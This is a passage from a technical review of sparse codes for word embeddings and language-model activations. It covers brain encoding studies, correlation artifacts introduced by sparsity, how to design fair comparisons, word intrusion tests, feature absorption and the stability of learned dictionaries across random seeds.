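In theory, a sparse code can either separate size from danger or merge them, so finding out what happens in real embeddings requires measurement. In the most direct study, *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) turned dense word embeddings into non-negative sparse codes and used both versions to predict brain activity in people listening to stories.

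The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. An encoding model is a regression that predicts a voxel's response from numbers that represent the words the person hears. If the model predicts well, researchers use its weights to describe what the voxel responds to.

The sparse codes predicted brain responses as well as the dense embeddings did, but Zeng and Gallant consider the weights on sparse codes easier to interpret. Each atom stands for an interpretable concept, so a voxel's weight on an atom shows how strongly the voxel responds to that concept. They argue that weights on a dense embedding can't be read this way because its concept directions overlap.

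### Why overlapping directions make regression weights ambiguous

The three features in a plane show the problem. Suppose a voxel responds to feature 1 alone, so its response is $y = z_1$. A dense encoding model predicts the response as $\beta^\top x$, where $\beta$ holds one weight for each coordinate. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best weights are

$$\beta = (DD^\top)^{-1} d_1 = \tfrac23\, d_1 ,$$

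because $DD^\top$ is $\tfrac32$ times the identity matrix. Since $x = Dz$, the prediction equals $(D^\top\beta)^\top z$, and the weights it implies for the three features are

$$D^\top \beta = \left(\tfrac23,\; -\tfrac13,\; -\tfrac13\right).$$

The voxel does not respond to features 2 and 3, but in the model they appear to suppress its response. For words that lack at least one of the three features, the non-negative sparse code is exact, so regressing the voxel's response on it gives the correct weights, (1, 0, 0).

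The dense weights can also be described in more than one way. The three directions sum to zero, so $\tfrac23 d_1$ is the same vector as $-\tfrac23 d_2 - \tfrac23 d_3$. The descriptions "responds to feature 1" and "is suppressed by features 2 and 3" therefore give identical predictions for every word, and we couldn't tell which is right from any amount of brain data. This is what Zeng and Gallant mean by calling the weights non-identifiable.

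If there were only as many features as dimensions, with linearly independent directions, enough data would give the correct weights even if the directions overlapped. But brain data are scarce and noisy, and correlated scores make the weights less certain. If two scores correlate at $r$, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, which is 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 for 0.95. When one weight comes out too high, the other tends to come out too low.

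Most encoding models use ridge regression, which keeps the weights stable by penalizing their squares. The penalty also spreads weight over correlated scores. For example, two scores might have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, with a voxel that follows only the first. If the penalty is 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the mean squared error, ridge regression gives weights of 0.60 and 0.16 instead of 1 and 0, even without noise. A brain map for the second concept would then include this voxel.

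Zeng and Gallant applied their model to time, space and number, whose representations in the cortex overlap. These concepts are also hard to separate in text, because English uses "long" and "short" for both durations and distances, and numbers are used with both hours and miles. Zeng and Gallant report that the sparse model disentangled the three, and that the maps of different concepts resembled each other in a structured way. So the recoding didn't make all concepts look unrelated.

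The accuracy of these maps depends on how well each atom isolates one concept. If the atom labelled "time" also has weight for words about distance, a voxel that responds to distance will appear on the map for time. Separate maps show that the atoms differ from each other, but not that each atom represents only one concept.

### How much better a sparse code could predict

In the plane, the dense model explains two thirds of the variance of a voxel that follows one feature, while the sparse code explains nearly all of it if few features are active at once. The gap grows with the number of features. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, the share of feature $i$ that a linear model can recover is $d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_i$. Summing over all $m$ features gives

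$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_i = \text{trace}\bigl((DD^\top)^{-1}DD^\top\bigr) = d ,$$

so the average share is $d/m$. With 2,000 features in 300 dimensions, it is 15 per cent.

If each voxel followed a single feature and the sparse code recovered the features well, the sparse model should predict much better than the dense one. Zeng and Gallant found that the two predicted about equally well. One possible reason is that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it probably responds to many features at once. Another is that real features are correlated, which lets 300 dimensions capture more of them. The code may also lose about as much information as it untangles. The result is compatible with good atoms, but it doesn't support them as a clear improvement would have.

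Other studies do find an improvement. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla replaced the neurons of image networks with sparse codes. Linear regression then typically matched these networks better to other networks and to brain responses.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can happen. Suppose two networks store the same 2,000 features in 300 dimensions each, but pack them in unrelated random ways. By the paper's formula, the pair would score only about 0.13 out of 1 on two standard similarity measures. A pair that shares fewer features can score higher if it packs them less tightly.

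To test whether the features were still recoverable, Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders that had access to the true features. Regression on the recovered features gave a score near 1 as long as there were enough dimensions for compressed sensing to work. Autoencoders trained without the true features, which are not available for word embeddings, restored only part of the agreement.

### Sparse features of words in context

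A word-level code gives "tie" the same atoms in a story about football and in one about clothes. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, instead took sparse features from the hidden states of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model. These hidden states depend on the preceding words. Eight people heard each of 200 sentences three times in a high-resolution scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the sparse features over its tokens and included average surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are, as another feature.

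The study used two existing autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and one with 32,000. The larger is a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which learns five nested sets of features. The first set has to give a rough reconstruction by itself, so it holds the most general features, and later sets add detail. For each voxel, lasso regression, which uses an ℓ1 penalty, selected a few features, and ridge regression then fitted their weights.

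The Matryoshka features predicted voxel responses about as well as the model's 2,304 dense coordinates did, using an average of only 18 features per voxel. They also did better than Zeng and Gallant's dictionary of 1,000 word-level features, which Lepori and colleagues tested on the same sentences with the same regression steps.

Context is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the two sets of features also differ in number and in the model they come from. The number of features alone seems a less likely explanation, because a regression restricted to the 128 most general Matryoshka features predicted better than one using the more than 30,000 others. Isolating the effect of context would require two dictionaries of the same size from the same model, one learned from isolated words and one from words in sentences. Better prediction also doesn't show that the contextual features are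 less mixed.

Earlier work had arranged voxels along a single line from concrete to abstract content, on which anything that lowers the response at one end has to raise it at the other. Using sparse features, Lepori and colleagues found that a feature for scenery lowered the predicted response of nearly all the abstract voxels, and a feature for emotions raised it in most of them. A feature for people involved in events also lowered the response of abstract voxels but did not reliably predict the response of concrete ones, a pattern that a single direction would hide.

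Some of the sparse scores were by-products of the method. Two of the features that the regressions often chose are active on the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. An activation of 1 on that token averages to 1/8 over a sentence of 8 tokens and 1/16 over a sentence of 16. All the sentences had the same number of words, but rare words split into more tokens, so sentences with rarer words get lower scores. If both features had a constant activation on first tokens, their scores would have a perfect but spurious correlation across sentences, which the sparse code wouldn't have prevented.

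### Correlations that remain among sparse features

Sparse features also leave regression weights partly ambiguous. When Lepori and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on each half of the sentences, 11 of the 15 most often chosen features were the same. Agreement was much lower for individual voxels. Of all the features chosen for an abstract voxel in either half, only 24 per cent were chosen in both, and for concrete voxels 19 per cent. With 100 sentences and thousands of features, lasso regression often has several correlated features that would do equally well, and the one it picks depends on noise.

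Concept correlations matter for claims that different brain regions respond to different concepts. In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to a story. The regions looked alike with dense features, and Kleinman and Goldstein attribute this to each dimension mixing several meanings. With sparse features, lasso regression selected different subsets of features for different regions.

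Lepori and colleagues tested whether features chosen for one voxel could predict the response of another. Within the language network, the features predicted voxels in a different region almost as well (0.50) as voxels in the same region (0.51). Two voxels can therefore have different lists of features and still respond to much the same content. The electrode recordings are much more precise in time and might show real differences that fMRI misses, but a transfer test would be better evidence than the lists alone.

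Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, measured the remaining correlation directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on two language models and predicted fMRI responses from eight people who each heard about six hours of stories. Their roughly 6,700 features for meaning had an effective dimensionality of only about 1,200. This measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. For $k$ features with equal variance and a mean squared correlation of $\overline{r^2}$, it equals

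$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\overline{r^2}} .$$

Solving for the correlation gives a typical value of just 0.026. In a table of feature pairs, that would look like almost perfect separation, yet it is enough to reduce 6,700 dimensions to 1,200. (Unequal variances also lower the participation ratio, so the true correlations could be even smaller.)

Groups of features can be informative even when the individual weights are not. Guo and colleagues used earlier neuroscience to predict which brain regions should respond most to five kinds of meaning, such as emotion, social content and space. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. Because they fixed the predictions in advance, this is good evidence that the features capture distinctions reflected in brain activity, at least for these five broad categories.

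### Why sparsity lowers correlation by itself

It is tempting to test a sparse code by checking whether its dimensions correlate less than the dense concept scores did. But correlations between sparse dimensions are small for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. Suppose two dimensions are each active, with value 1, for a share $p$ of words, and both are active for a share $q$. Their correlation is

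$$\frac{q - p^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

| Words active on each dimension | Overlap between the two sets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | −1.00 |
| 50% | Half of each set | 0.00 |
| 1% | None | −0.01 |
| 1% | Half of each set | 0.49 |

Two dimensions that are each active for 1 per cent of words, and never for the same word, correlate at −0.01 whatever they mean. Dimensions for large things and small things would therefore have the same correlation as dimensions for large things and opera. Sparsity hides nearly all negative associations in this way, but two dimensions that share half their words still correlate strongly.

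Even simple thresholding can greatly reduce the correlation between two concepts. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.5, and each is replaced with 1 for its top 1 per cent of words and 0 for the rest, the correlation falls to 0.12, because about 0.13 per cent of words are in both top groups. This uses no dictionary or learning, and whatever leaked from one concept's score into the other still affects which words get a 1.

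Splitting a concept over several dimensions has a similar effect. Suppose one dimension is active for animals and another for dangerous things, each covering 4 per cent of words, and half of the animals are dangerous. The two dimensions correlate at 0.48. If each is split into four non-overlapping dimensions that cover 1 per cent of words each, the average correlation between an animal dimension and a danger dimension falls to 0.12, however the words are divided. Adding the four parts of each concept together restores the 0.48, so the split hasn't separated animals from danger.

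Larger dictionaries split concepts like this. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a new sparse coding method, gives an example in which one plant atom matches several atoms in a dictionary four times as large, covering subjects such as plant species, cultivation and flowers. The activations of these finer atoms overlap by only 0.11 to 0.21. The finer distinctions may well be useful, but the low overlap doesn't show that any of the atoms is unmixed with other concepts, such as food or gardening.

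A sparse code can also remove a correlation by leaving out a concept that applies. SpLiCE is a method that rewrites image embeddings as sparse, non-negative sums of atoms named after words. Zhou and Gerych (2026) found in *ConceptBasis* that SpLiCE could give a picture of a tiger the atom "tiger" but a weight of zero for "animal". Once "tiger" accounts for most of the vector, adding "animal" improves the fit too little to outweigh the sparsity penalty. The scores for "tiger" and "animal" may then hardly correlate, although every tiger is an animal.

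This was the usual outcome. Across 174 concepts, the atom with a concept's own name had a weight of zero for an average of 92.7 per cent of the images that showed the concept, and 41 of the atoms were never active for any such image. Given one image with a concept and one without, the named atom's weight ranked them correctly about 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 91 per cent for projection on an ordinary concept direction. (SpLiCE used a different image model from the projections, which may explain part of the difference.)

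Falling overlap between concept vectors is weak evidence of disentanglement without a check on what the scores measure. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) interprets it as a sign of disentanglement in an image network. The average overlap fell from 0.160 with 600 sparse dimensions to 0.082 with 4,096, then rose to 0.104 with 8,192. The 600-dimension baseline is a small sparse autoencoder that stands in for the dense network.

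Classification accuracy with the codes did not improve as the overlap fell, staying between about 88 and 90 per cent. The overlap had already dropped to 0.104 with 1,024 dimensions, but at that size the autoencoder failed to reconstruct 73 per cent of the variance. The overlap may have fallen there only because the code had discarded much of what the concepts had in common.

### Designing a fair comparison

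To test whether a sparse code reduces the correlation between size and danger in GloVe, we need to measure the same concepts on the same words before and after the transformation. The correlation between size and danger scores for animals is not comparable with the average correlation between 1,000 atoms over the whole vocabulary. Most pairs of atoms concern unrelated subjects, so their average correlation would be low even if the code had not changed the correlation between size and danger.

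We also have to rebuild the concept directions in the sparse space from the codes of the seed words. This recombines any concept that the dictionary has split, provided the seed words cover its parts. Six seed words with five atoms each use at most 30 atoms. In a dictionary of 2,000 atoms assigned at random, 93 per cent of words would share none of those 30 and score exactly zero. Related words share atoms more often than random assignment would predict, but a sparse direction will probably still need many more seed words than a dense one.

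Directions also have to be estimated the same way in both spaces, because the estimation method can itself produce overlap. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $d_a$ and $d_b$ of length one, and words with either feature are 20 percentage points more likely to have the other than words without it. The difference between the average vectors of words with and without each feature is then $d_a + 0.2\,d_b$ for the first and $d_b + 0.2\,d_a$ for the second. The cosine between these differences is $0.4/1.04 \approx 0.38$, although the embedding stores the two features in perpendicular directions.

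Zhou and Gerych found that the measured cosines between directions for 256 visual concepts depended on how the directions were estimated. Directions from differences between group averages had a root-mean-square cosine of 0.171. For the same embeddings, this fell to 0.111 when they used a regression on all the concepts together, which holds the other concepts constant. An analyst who used averages for the dense embedding and regression for the sparse code would mistake a reduction caused by the estimator for an effect of the code.

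Random dictionaries can be used to test whether sparsity alone reduces the correlation between concept directions. One can draw as many random atoms as the learned dictionary has, encode the same words with the same number of active atoms, rebuild the directions and recompute the correlation. If it falls as much as with the learned atoms, the reduction is not due to learning. Random atoms will reconstruct the words less accurately, so a second control should use enough random atoms per word to match the learned dictionary's error.

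Finally, the target correlation should be the one between human ratings (0.6 in this invented example), not zero. The accuracy of the scores also matters.

| Scores | Correlation with own ratings | Correlation expected from the ratings | Correlation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Sparse | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The third column multiplies the human correlation of 0.6 by the accuracy of both scores, to allow for random error. The dense scores also correlate at 0.60, but 0.22 of that has no basis in the ratings. The sparse scores correlate at only 0.30 because they are noisier, and they have almost no leak. Comparing these two correlations directly with the human 0.6 would wrongly suggest that the dense scores are right and the sparse scores are much too independent.

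Aiming for zero overlap can also make scores less useful. Zhou and Gerych trained small networks to reshape image embeddings, then measured how often the sum of ten concept directions ranked the right image among the top five of 278.

| Method | Overlap between directions | Right image in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No training for separation | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| The same, with directions whitened afterwards | 0 | 65.7% |
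| Training to separate the directions | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| Training on the retrieval task itself | 0.104 | 82.2% |

Reducing overlap helped, but the directions with no overlap did worse than two sets that still overlapped. The plain group averages overlapped the most but worked best for recognising a single concept, because related concepts can serve as clues.

None of these studies meets all four conditions. The table shows how close three of them come.

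| Study | Same items in both spaces | Directions rebuilt | Random control | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | Yes, sentences | No | Features from mismatched sentences | Brain responses |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes, stories | No | Random subsets of the learned features | Brain responses |
| Zhou and Gerych | Yes, images | Yes, but only in dense spaces | None | Zero overlap |

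The random subsets that Guo and colleagues used can show that features for meaning predict brain activity better than other learned features, but not that learned atoms predict it better than random ones. Zeng and Gallant used the same stories for both versions. Their abstract reports that the two versions predicted equally well, but it doesn't report correlations between concepts. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline used human correlations for 28 scales as the target, but they compared dense embeddings with whitened ones and didn't test a sparse code.

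A fair comparison is already possible, because any of the sparse methods can recode the GloVe vectors of the words that Grand and colleagues had people rate. A single pair of features rated for 34 animals would give a very uncertain result, so the comparison should pool many feature pairs across all nine categories in their study.

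## Whether each sparse dimension carries one meaning

Two dimensions of a sparse code can be nearly uncorrelated even if each mixes several concepts. To find out whether a dimension carries one meaning, researchers ask people whether its top words belong together, or compare the dimension with properties that people attribute to things. Sparse codes of word embeddings usually do better on these tests than dense vectors. Most known failures were found in language models, whose dictionaries are much larger, but several follow from sparsity itself and should also affect GloVe.

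### Word intrusion tests

In a word intrusion test, a person sees five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Four are the top words of one dimension, and the fifth, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking. In most versions, the intruder must also be in the top 10 per cent on some other dimension. Faruqui and colleagues give the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

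They gave three judges 100 such questions about dense vectors and 100 about their sparse codes, from four embeddings. Subramanian and colleagues later ran a larger test with paid online workers, on up to 300 dimensions per embedding, and Templeton ran another on fastText vectors. Both tests included Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding for comparison.

| Embedding | Dense vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding | The later study's own method |
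|---|---|---|---|
| Four embeddings pooled | 57% | 71% | |
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% (SPINE) |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% (SPINE) |
| fastText | 31% | 77% | 80% (atoms that are words) |

The 23 per cent for dense GloVe is hardly distinguishable from guessing, since the standard error with 300 questions is about 2 points. We should expect this of coordinates with no guaranteed meaning. The much higher 57 per cent in the first row may be due to the choice of dimensions, because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 with the highest variance in each embedding. Their gain of 14 points is only about twice its standard error, whereas SPINE's gain of 45 points on GloVe is far too large to be due to chance.

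The same sparse coding method scored 28 per cent on the word intrusion test in Subramanian and colleagues' study and 77 per cent in Templeton's. Templeton gave the method 3,000 dimensions, whereas Subramanian and colleagues gave it 1,000. They also tuned SPINE to an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words fit together, but ran the sparse coding method with settings that its inventors had chosen for a word-similarity task. Templeton's test was probably easier, because it used only common lower-case words and the intruder didn't have to rank high on another dimension. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies, but they still depend on how each method was tuned.

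The interpretability of SPINE's dimensions seems to depend heavily on the vocabulary. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues applied SPINE to word2vec vectors for 323,000 French words in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?* (2022), whereas the original study used about 15,000 common English words. Nineteen master's students saw three top words from a dimension and an intruder, and could say that they were unsure. They confidently identified the intruder in 36 per cent of tasks, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Including tasks in which they hesitated between the intruder and another word raises the figure to 56 per cent. In 19 per cent of tasks, they saw no connection between any of the words. The language and answer format also differed from the original study, but rare words are a plausible cause of the low scores, since their vectors are learned from few occurrences.

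A high score on the intrusion test also doesn't show that a method has found the underlying features. Templeton used the vectors of ordinary words as atoms, without trying to separate their features, and these scored slightly higher than learned atoms. Similar words lie close together in a dense embedding, so any direction that points into a cluster will have related words at the top. Random vectors have no such clusters, so people could only guess. The test shows that an atom points to a group of related words, but those words may share several features.

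The top four words also don't represent everything a dimension responds to. A SPINE unit can be fully active for as many as 2,250 of its 15,000 words. If a tenth of those 2,250 belong to a second topic, four drawn at random will all come from the main topic 66 per cent of the time. One of the sparse dimensions that Faruqui and colleagues list has the top words "stadium", "belt", "championship", "toll", "ride" and "coach", which seem to combine sport with road travel.

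A dimension can mean something other than its name suggests. When Templeton trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, most of the heavily weighted atoms were obvious ones such as "dreadful" and "fabulous", but "shall" also had a large positive weight. The top words on that dimension were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it apparently measures a formal, old-fashioned tone, which angry reviewers rarely use. Names are usually helpful, though: in the intrusion test, showing people the atom's name raised accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent.

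To read a word's whole code, a person also needs it to have few active dimensions. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, aim for about ten because people list roughly that many properties when they describe a thing. They kept only the strongest dimensions of each word's SPINE code and measured how well the similarities between words still agreed with human ratings, rather than running intrusion tests. Agreement changed little down to 50 active dimensions and fell at ten. Agreement also changed little when they kept only the 50 largest of the 300 coordinates in ordinary word2vec vectors, so a code can still agree with human ratings after this reduction without having meaningful dimensions.

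### Matching dimensions to properties that people list

A stricter test is whether a dimension corresponds to a particular property. Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, used a survey in which people had listed the properties of 541 things. For an apple, these include being a fruit, being red and growing on trees. Derby and colleagues compared eight dense embeddings with sparse versions of the same data. Two pairs came from text (GloVe and word2vec), two from images and four from both.

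For each property, the researchers found the single dimension in each embedding whose values had the highest rank correlation with it. Averaged over the eight pairs, the sparse version had the better match for 63.2 per cent of properties. The dense embeddings had more dimensions (1,000 compared with 200 for text), which gave them more chances of a good match. When the researchers reduced the dense embeddings to the same size as the sparse ones, the sparse version had the better match for 81.1 per cent.

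However, the test favours sparse dimensions even if they are no more meaningful. The average property applies to about 3 per cent of the things, and Derby and colleagues tuned their codes to be equally sparse. If a property applies to a share $p$ of the things, its rank correlation with a dimension on which all values differ can't exceed

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)} ,$$

which is 0.30 for $p = 0.03$. A dense dimension reaches only this value even if every thing with the property scores higher than every thing without it, because it also ranks the other 97 per cent, and that order counts as error. A sparse dimension gives them all the same value, zero. It can get a correlation close to 1, and still gets about 0.48 if it is active for 3 per cent of things and only half of those have the property.

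Reducing the embeddings to equal size doesn't remove this advantage, because they are still dense. A fairer control would set all but the top 3 per cent of values on each dense dimension to zero before comparing. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 81.1 per cent reflects better dimensions.

Derby and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict each property from a whole vector. Dense GloVe scored 37.0 and sparse GloVe 35.9 on a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and recall, so both contain about the same information. For a combined text-and-image embedding, the classifiers trained on sparse vectors gave a few dimensions very large weights, while those trained on dense vectors spread the weight widely. This fits the idea that sparse dimensions are closer to single properties, but the dense vectors had 7,144 coordinates and the sparse ones 200, and a classifier that penalises squared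 weights spreads them more thinly when there are more coordinates.

### GloVe compared with random vectors

Sparse methods can find meaningful features only if the embedding has a sparse structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested GloVe for such structure by training sparse autoencoders on its 300-dimensional vectors and on random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They varied the sparsity penalty and measured how much variance the autoencoder explained at each level of sparsity. If GloVe vectors are sums of a few features, an autoencoder should need fewer active units for them than for the random vectors.

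For comparison, Heap and colleagues repeated the procedure on artificial vectors that were sparse sums of known features. The autoencoders did much better on these than on matching random vectors. The gap was smaller for GloVe, which suggests that its vectors are less cleanly sparse than the artificial ones.

The experiment doesn't rule out sparse features in GloVe. Real vectors contain noise and encode scales such as size, on which most things have some value, and both would narrow the gap. But GloVe also has a few directions with unusually high variance, which make its vectors easier to reconstruct whether or not they are sparse. If the random vectors didn't have directions with equally high variance, part of the gap has nothing to do with sparse features. The result also comes from a single random seed, and Heap and colleagues show it as a plot without estimating how many features a GloVe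 vector contains. The recovery guarantees depend on sparsity, and the result leaves sparsity less certain for GloVe than for the data in most theoretical work.

When GloVe vectors were passed through a small, untrained network, the output looked sparser than the input. Such a network has learned nothing about meaning, so a good balance of sparsity and accuracy is weak evidence that the units of a code are meaningful.

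In their main experiment, they found a similar result for language-model activations. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with parameters replaced by random numbers. A larger language model described each autoencoder unit from examples, then used that description to judge where the unit was active. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

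The units of the random copies often responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, later layers had units that responded to a wider range of tokens, as units for abstract concepts should. The average description score doesn't capture this difference. Word intrusion tests on GloVe avoid this problem, because the top words of a dimension are always different words and people have to see what connects them.

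### Several senses of one word

Ambiguous words can test whether a unit carries one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that many units in language-model activations don't distinguish a word's senses. For each of 407 nouns and verbs, they collected sentences for two clearly different senses, such as "bank" as a financial institution and as the side of a river. They counted a unit as blending the senses if it was active for both and its average activations differed by less than half a standard deviation.

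By this measure, 18 to 36 per cent of the active units blended senses, depending on the layer and the model (GPT-2 or Pythia-410M). A larger dictionary didn't reduce the share. In one layer of GPT-2, it rose from 17.7 per cent with 32,000 units to 22.4 per cent with 128,000.

Some of these units may have a single meaning that both senses share. A unit for nouns should respond equally to both kinds of bank, and so should a unit that recognises the written word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the main cause is the word form, and they have good evidence from the models' own neurons. In all nine models they tested, activations were more alike for one word in two senses than for two words with the same sense. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the first case and 0.076 for the second.

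Word form is a less convincing explanation for the paper's main example of a single unit. That unit responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active for 47.5 per cent of all inputs. A unit that responds to so many words can't identify any one of them. It may track something more general, such as grammar or position in the sentence.

As a remedy, Ait Hou and Hwa select neurons that respond differently to the two senses. A classifier using only the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified the intended sense 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent using all neurons and 83.6 per cent using those that don't distinguish senses. The gain over using all neurons is small, and the selection requires sentences already labelled by sense.

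*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that one autoencoder design can reconstruct activations more accurately than another at the same sparsity without having more units with a single meaning. Reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, the usual measures for comparing sparse methods, are therefore a poor guide to which dictionary is better for studying concepts.

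These percentages don't apply to GloVe, which gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence. A sparse code of that vector can't show which sense a writer intended. At most, it can give each sense its own atom, and sometimes it does. In the SPINE code that Subramanian and colleagues made from word2vec, one of the top dimensions for "remote" includes the words "villages", "hamlet" and "huts", and another includes "button", "click" and "keyboard". In their code from GloVe, the top three dimensions for "remote" all concern places.

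Guillot and colleagues give an example in which a method that doesn't use a dense embedding separates a word's senses better. They compared the top three dimensions for "mint" in SPINE, which makes a dense embedding sparse, and in SINr, which groups words by how often they occur together and uses each group as a dimension. In SINr, the three dimensions concern cooking, guitars (probably because sellers describe them as in mint condition) and coins. In SPINE, two concern food, and the third combines "dial", "screams", "vibration" and "spadefoot". This is only one word, but it shows that a sparse code of a dense embedding can contain meaningless dimensions alongside good ones.

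### Splitting one concept over several dimensions

Even if each dimension has a single meaning, there may be no dimension that covers the whole concept a researcher wants to study. For example, two of the top SPINE dimensions for "mathematics" in the GloVe version are about university life. One has "faculty", "chemistry" and "bachelor" among its top words, and the other has "professor", "degree" and "bachelor".

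If a concept splits into four equal parts, a dimension for one part misses three quarters of the words the concept applies to. Even if it never responds to a wrong word, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.4. An intrusion test wouldn't reveal the split, because the dimension's top words still belong together.

Splitting a concept across dimensions can also make intrusion tests harder to interpret. When Prouteau and colleagues tested two versions of SINr, students confidently found the intruder in 35 per cent of tasks with 4,708 dimensions and 31 per cent with 22,807. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the larger version has more redundant dimensions. An intruder has to rank high on some other dimension, and if that dimension covers part of the same concept, the intruder may fit with the other words.

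The simplest remedy is to add the parts together, for example by rebuilding a concept direction from seed words, but the researcher then has to know which concept to look for.

### Absorption of a general feature by a specific one

When a concept is split across several dimensions, those dimensions together still cover it. Absorption leaves gaps: a dimension seems to represent a general concept but is inactive for some words that belong to it, because a more specific dimension is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this in language-model activations. In one of its examples, a dimension for words that begin with "s" is inactive for "short", because a separate dimension for "short" already supplies the information about its first letter.

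The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose that "pet" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length one, and that every word for a kind of dog has both features. An atom halfway between the two directions then lowers the loss for each of these words by 0.19, as it did with the same penalty for things that are both large and dangerous. The earlier atom fitted wasps badly because they are dangerous but not large. The dog words include no such exception, so the new atom lowers the loss for all of them.

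Absorption can remove a correlation that reflects meaning. If 10 per cent of words name pets and 4 per cent name dogs, accurate scores for the two concepts correlate at 0.61. After absorption, the pet unit is active only for the other 6 per cent, never together with the dog unit, and the correlation is −0.05. Correlations alone might suggest that the code had separated two overlapping concepts, although the pet unit is now inactive for dogs. The image codes that Zhou and Gerych studied had a similar problem.

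Matryoshka autoencoders, like the one Lepori and colleagues used, are the best-known remedy for absorption. The first of their nested sets has to reconstruct the input by itself, so a general unit in it, such as the pet unit, has to be active for dogs even if a later set has a more specific unit for them. For a dog, the first set's squared error is 2 if the pet unit is inactive, because the set then reconstructs nothing, and about 1 if the unit is active. This difference is much larger than the 0.19 that absorption saves.

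*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports less absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B, but slightly less accurate reconstruction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes another approach, which groups specific units under general ones, and reports that this approach needs the causal inner product to learn meaningful features.

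Nested sets can mix meanings in a different way. Suppose 60 of 100 pet words have only the feature "pet", the other 40 have both "pet" and "dog", and the first set has room for one unit. The direction that best reconstructs all 100 words has a cosine of 0.45 with the dog direction, so a word for a dog will score higher on the pet unit than a word for a cat. If the 100 words are instead split equally among ten kinds of pet, each with its own perpendicular direction, the cosine with each kind is only about 0.1. Nested sets should therefore work best for general concepts that no single kind dominates.

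A less restrictive limit on the number of active atoms can also help, as it did in the text-embedding experiments of Peng and colleagues.

### Different dictionaries from different starting points

If a dictionary recovers the true features, training it again from another random starting point should give the same atoms. Dictionaries trained on language model activations often fail this test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on activations from Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the random seed. Only 30 per cent of the units were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than those with the top-k rule, even at the same sparsity.

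For word embeddings, the evidence is more encouraging but less precise. Arora and colleagues learned dictionaries of about 2,000 atoms, which came out fairly similar from different starting points. A smaller dictionary may be more stable because it holds mainly common features, which leave less room for arbitrary choices.

Guillot and colleagues trained SPINE ten times on word2vec vectors from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. On one test, SPINE's correlation with human similarity ratings averaged 0.65. Its standard deviation across runs was 0.006, compared with 0.002 for word2vec. These scores varied little, but the test depends only on the angles between word vectors. Two runs could therefore have completely different dimensions and still score the same, just as rotating an embedding changes its dimensions but not its score. Testing whether SPINE's dimensions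 are stable would require matching them between runs, for instance by comparing the words that activate them.

Researchers can train several dictionaries and keep only the units that recur, which would leave about 39,000 of the 131,000 units in the Llama experiment. The rest may still be meaningful, since two dictionaries may divide the same concept in different but equally reasonable ways. But a researcher who interprets a unit that appears in only one run can't know whether someone else would find it.

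### Scales, circles and units whose meaning depends on context

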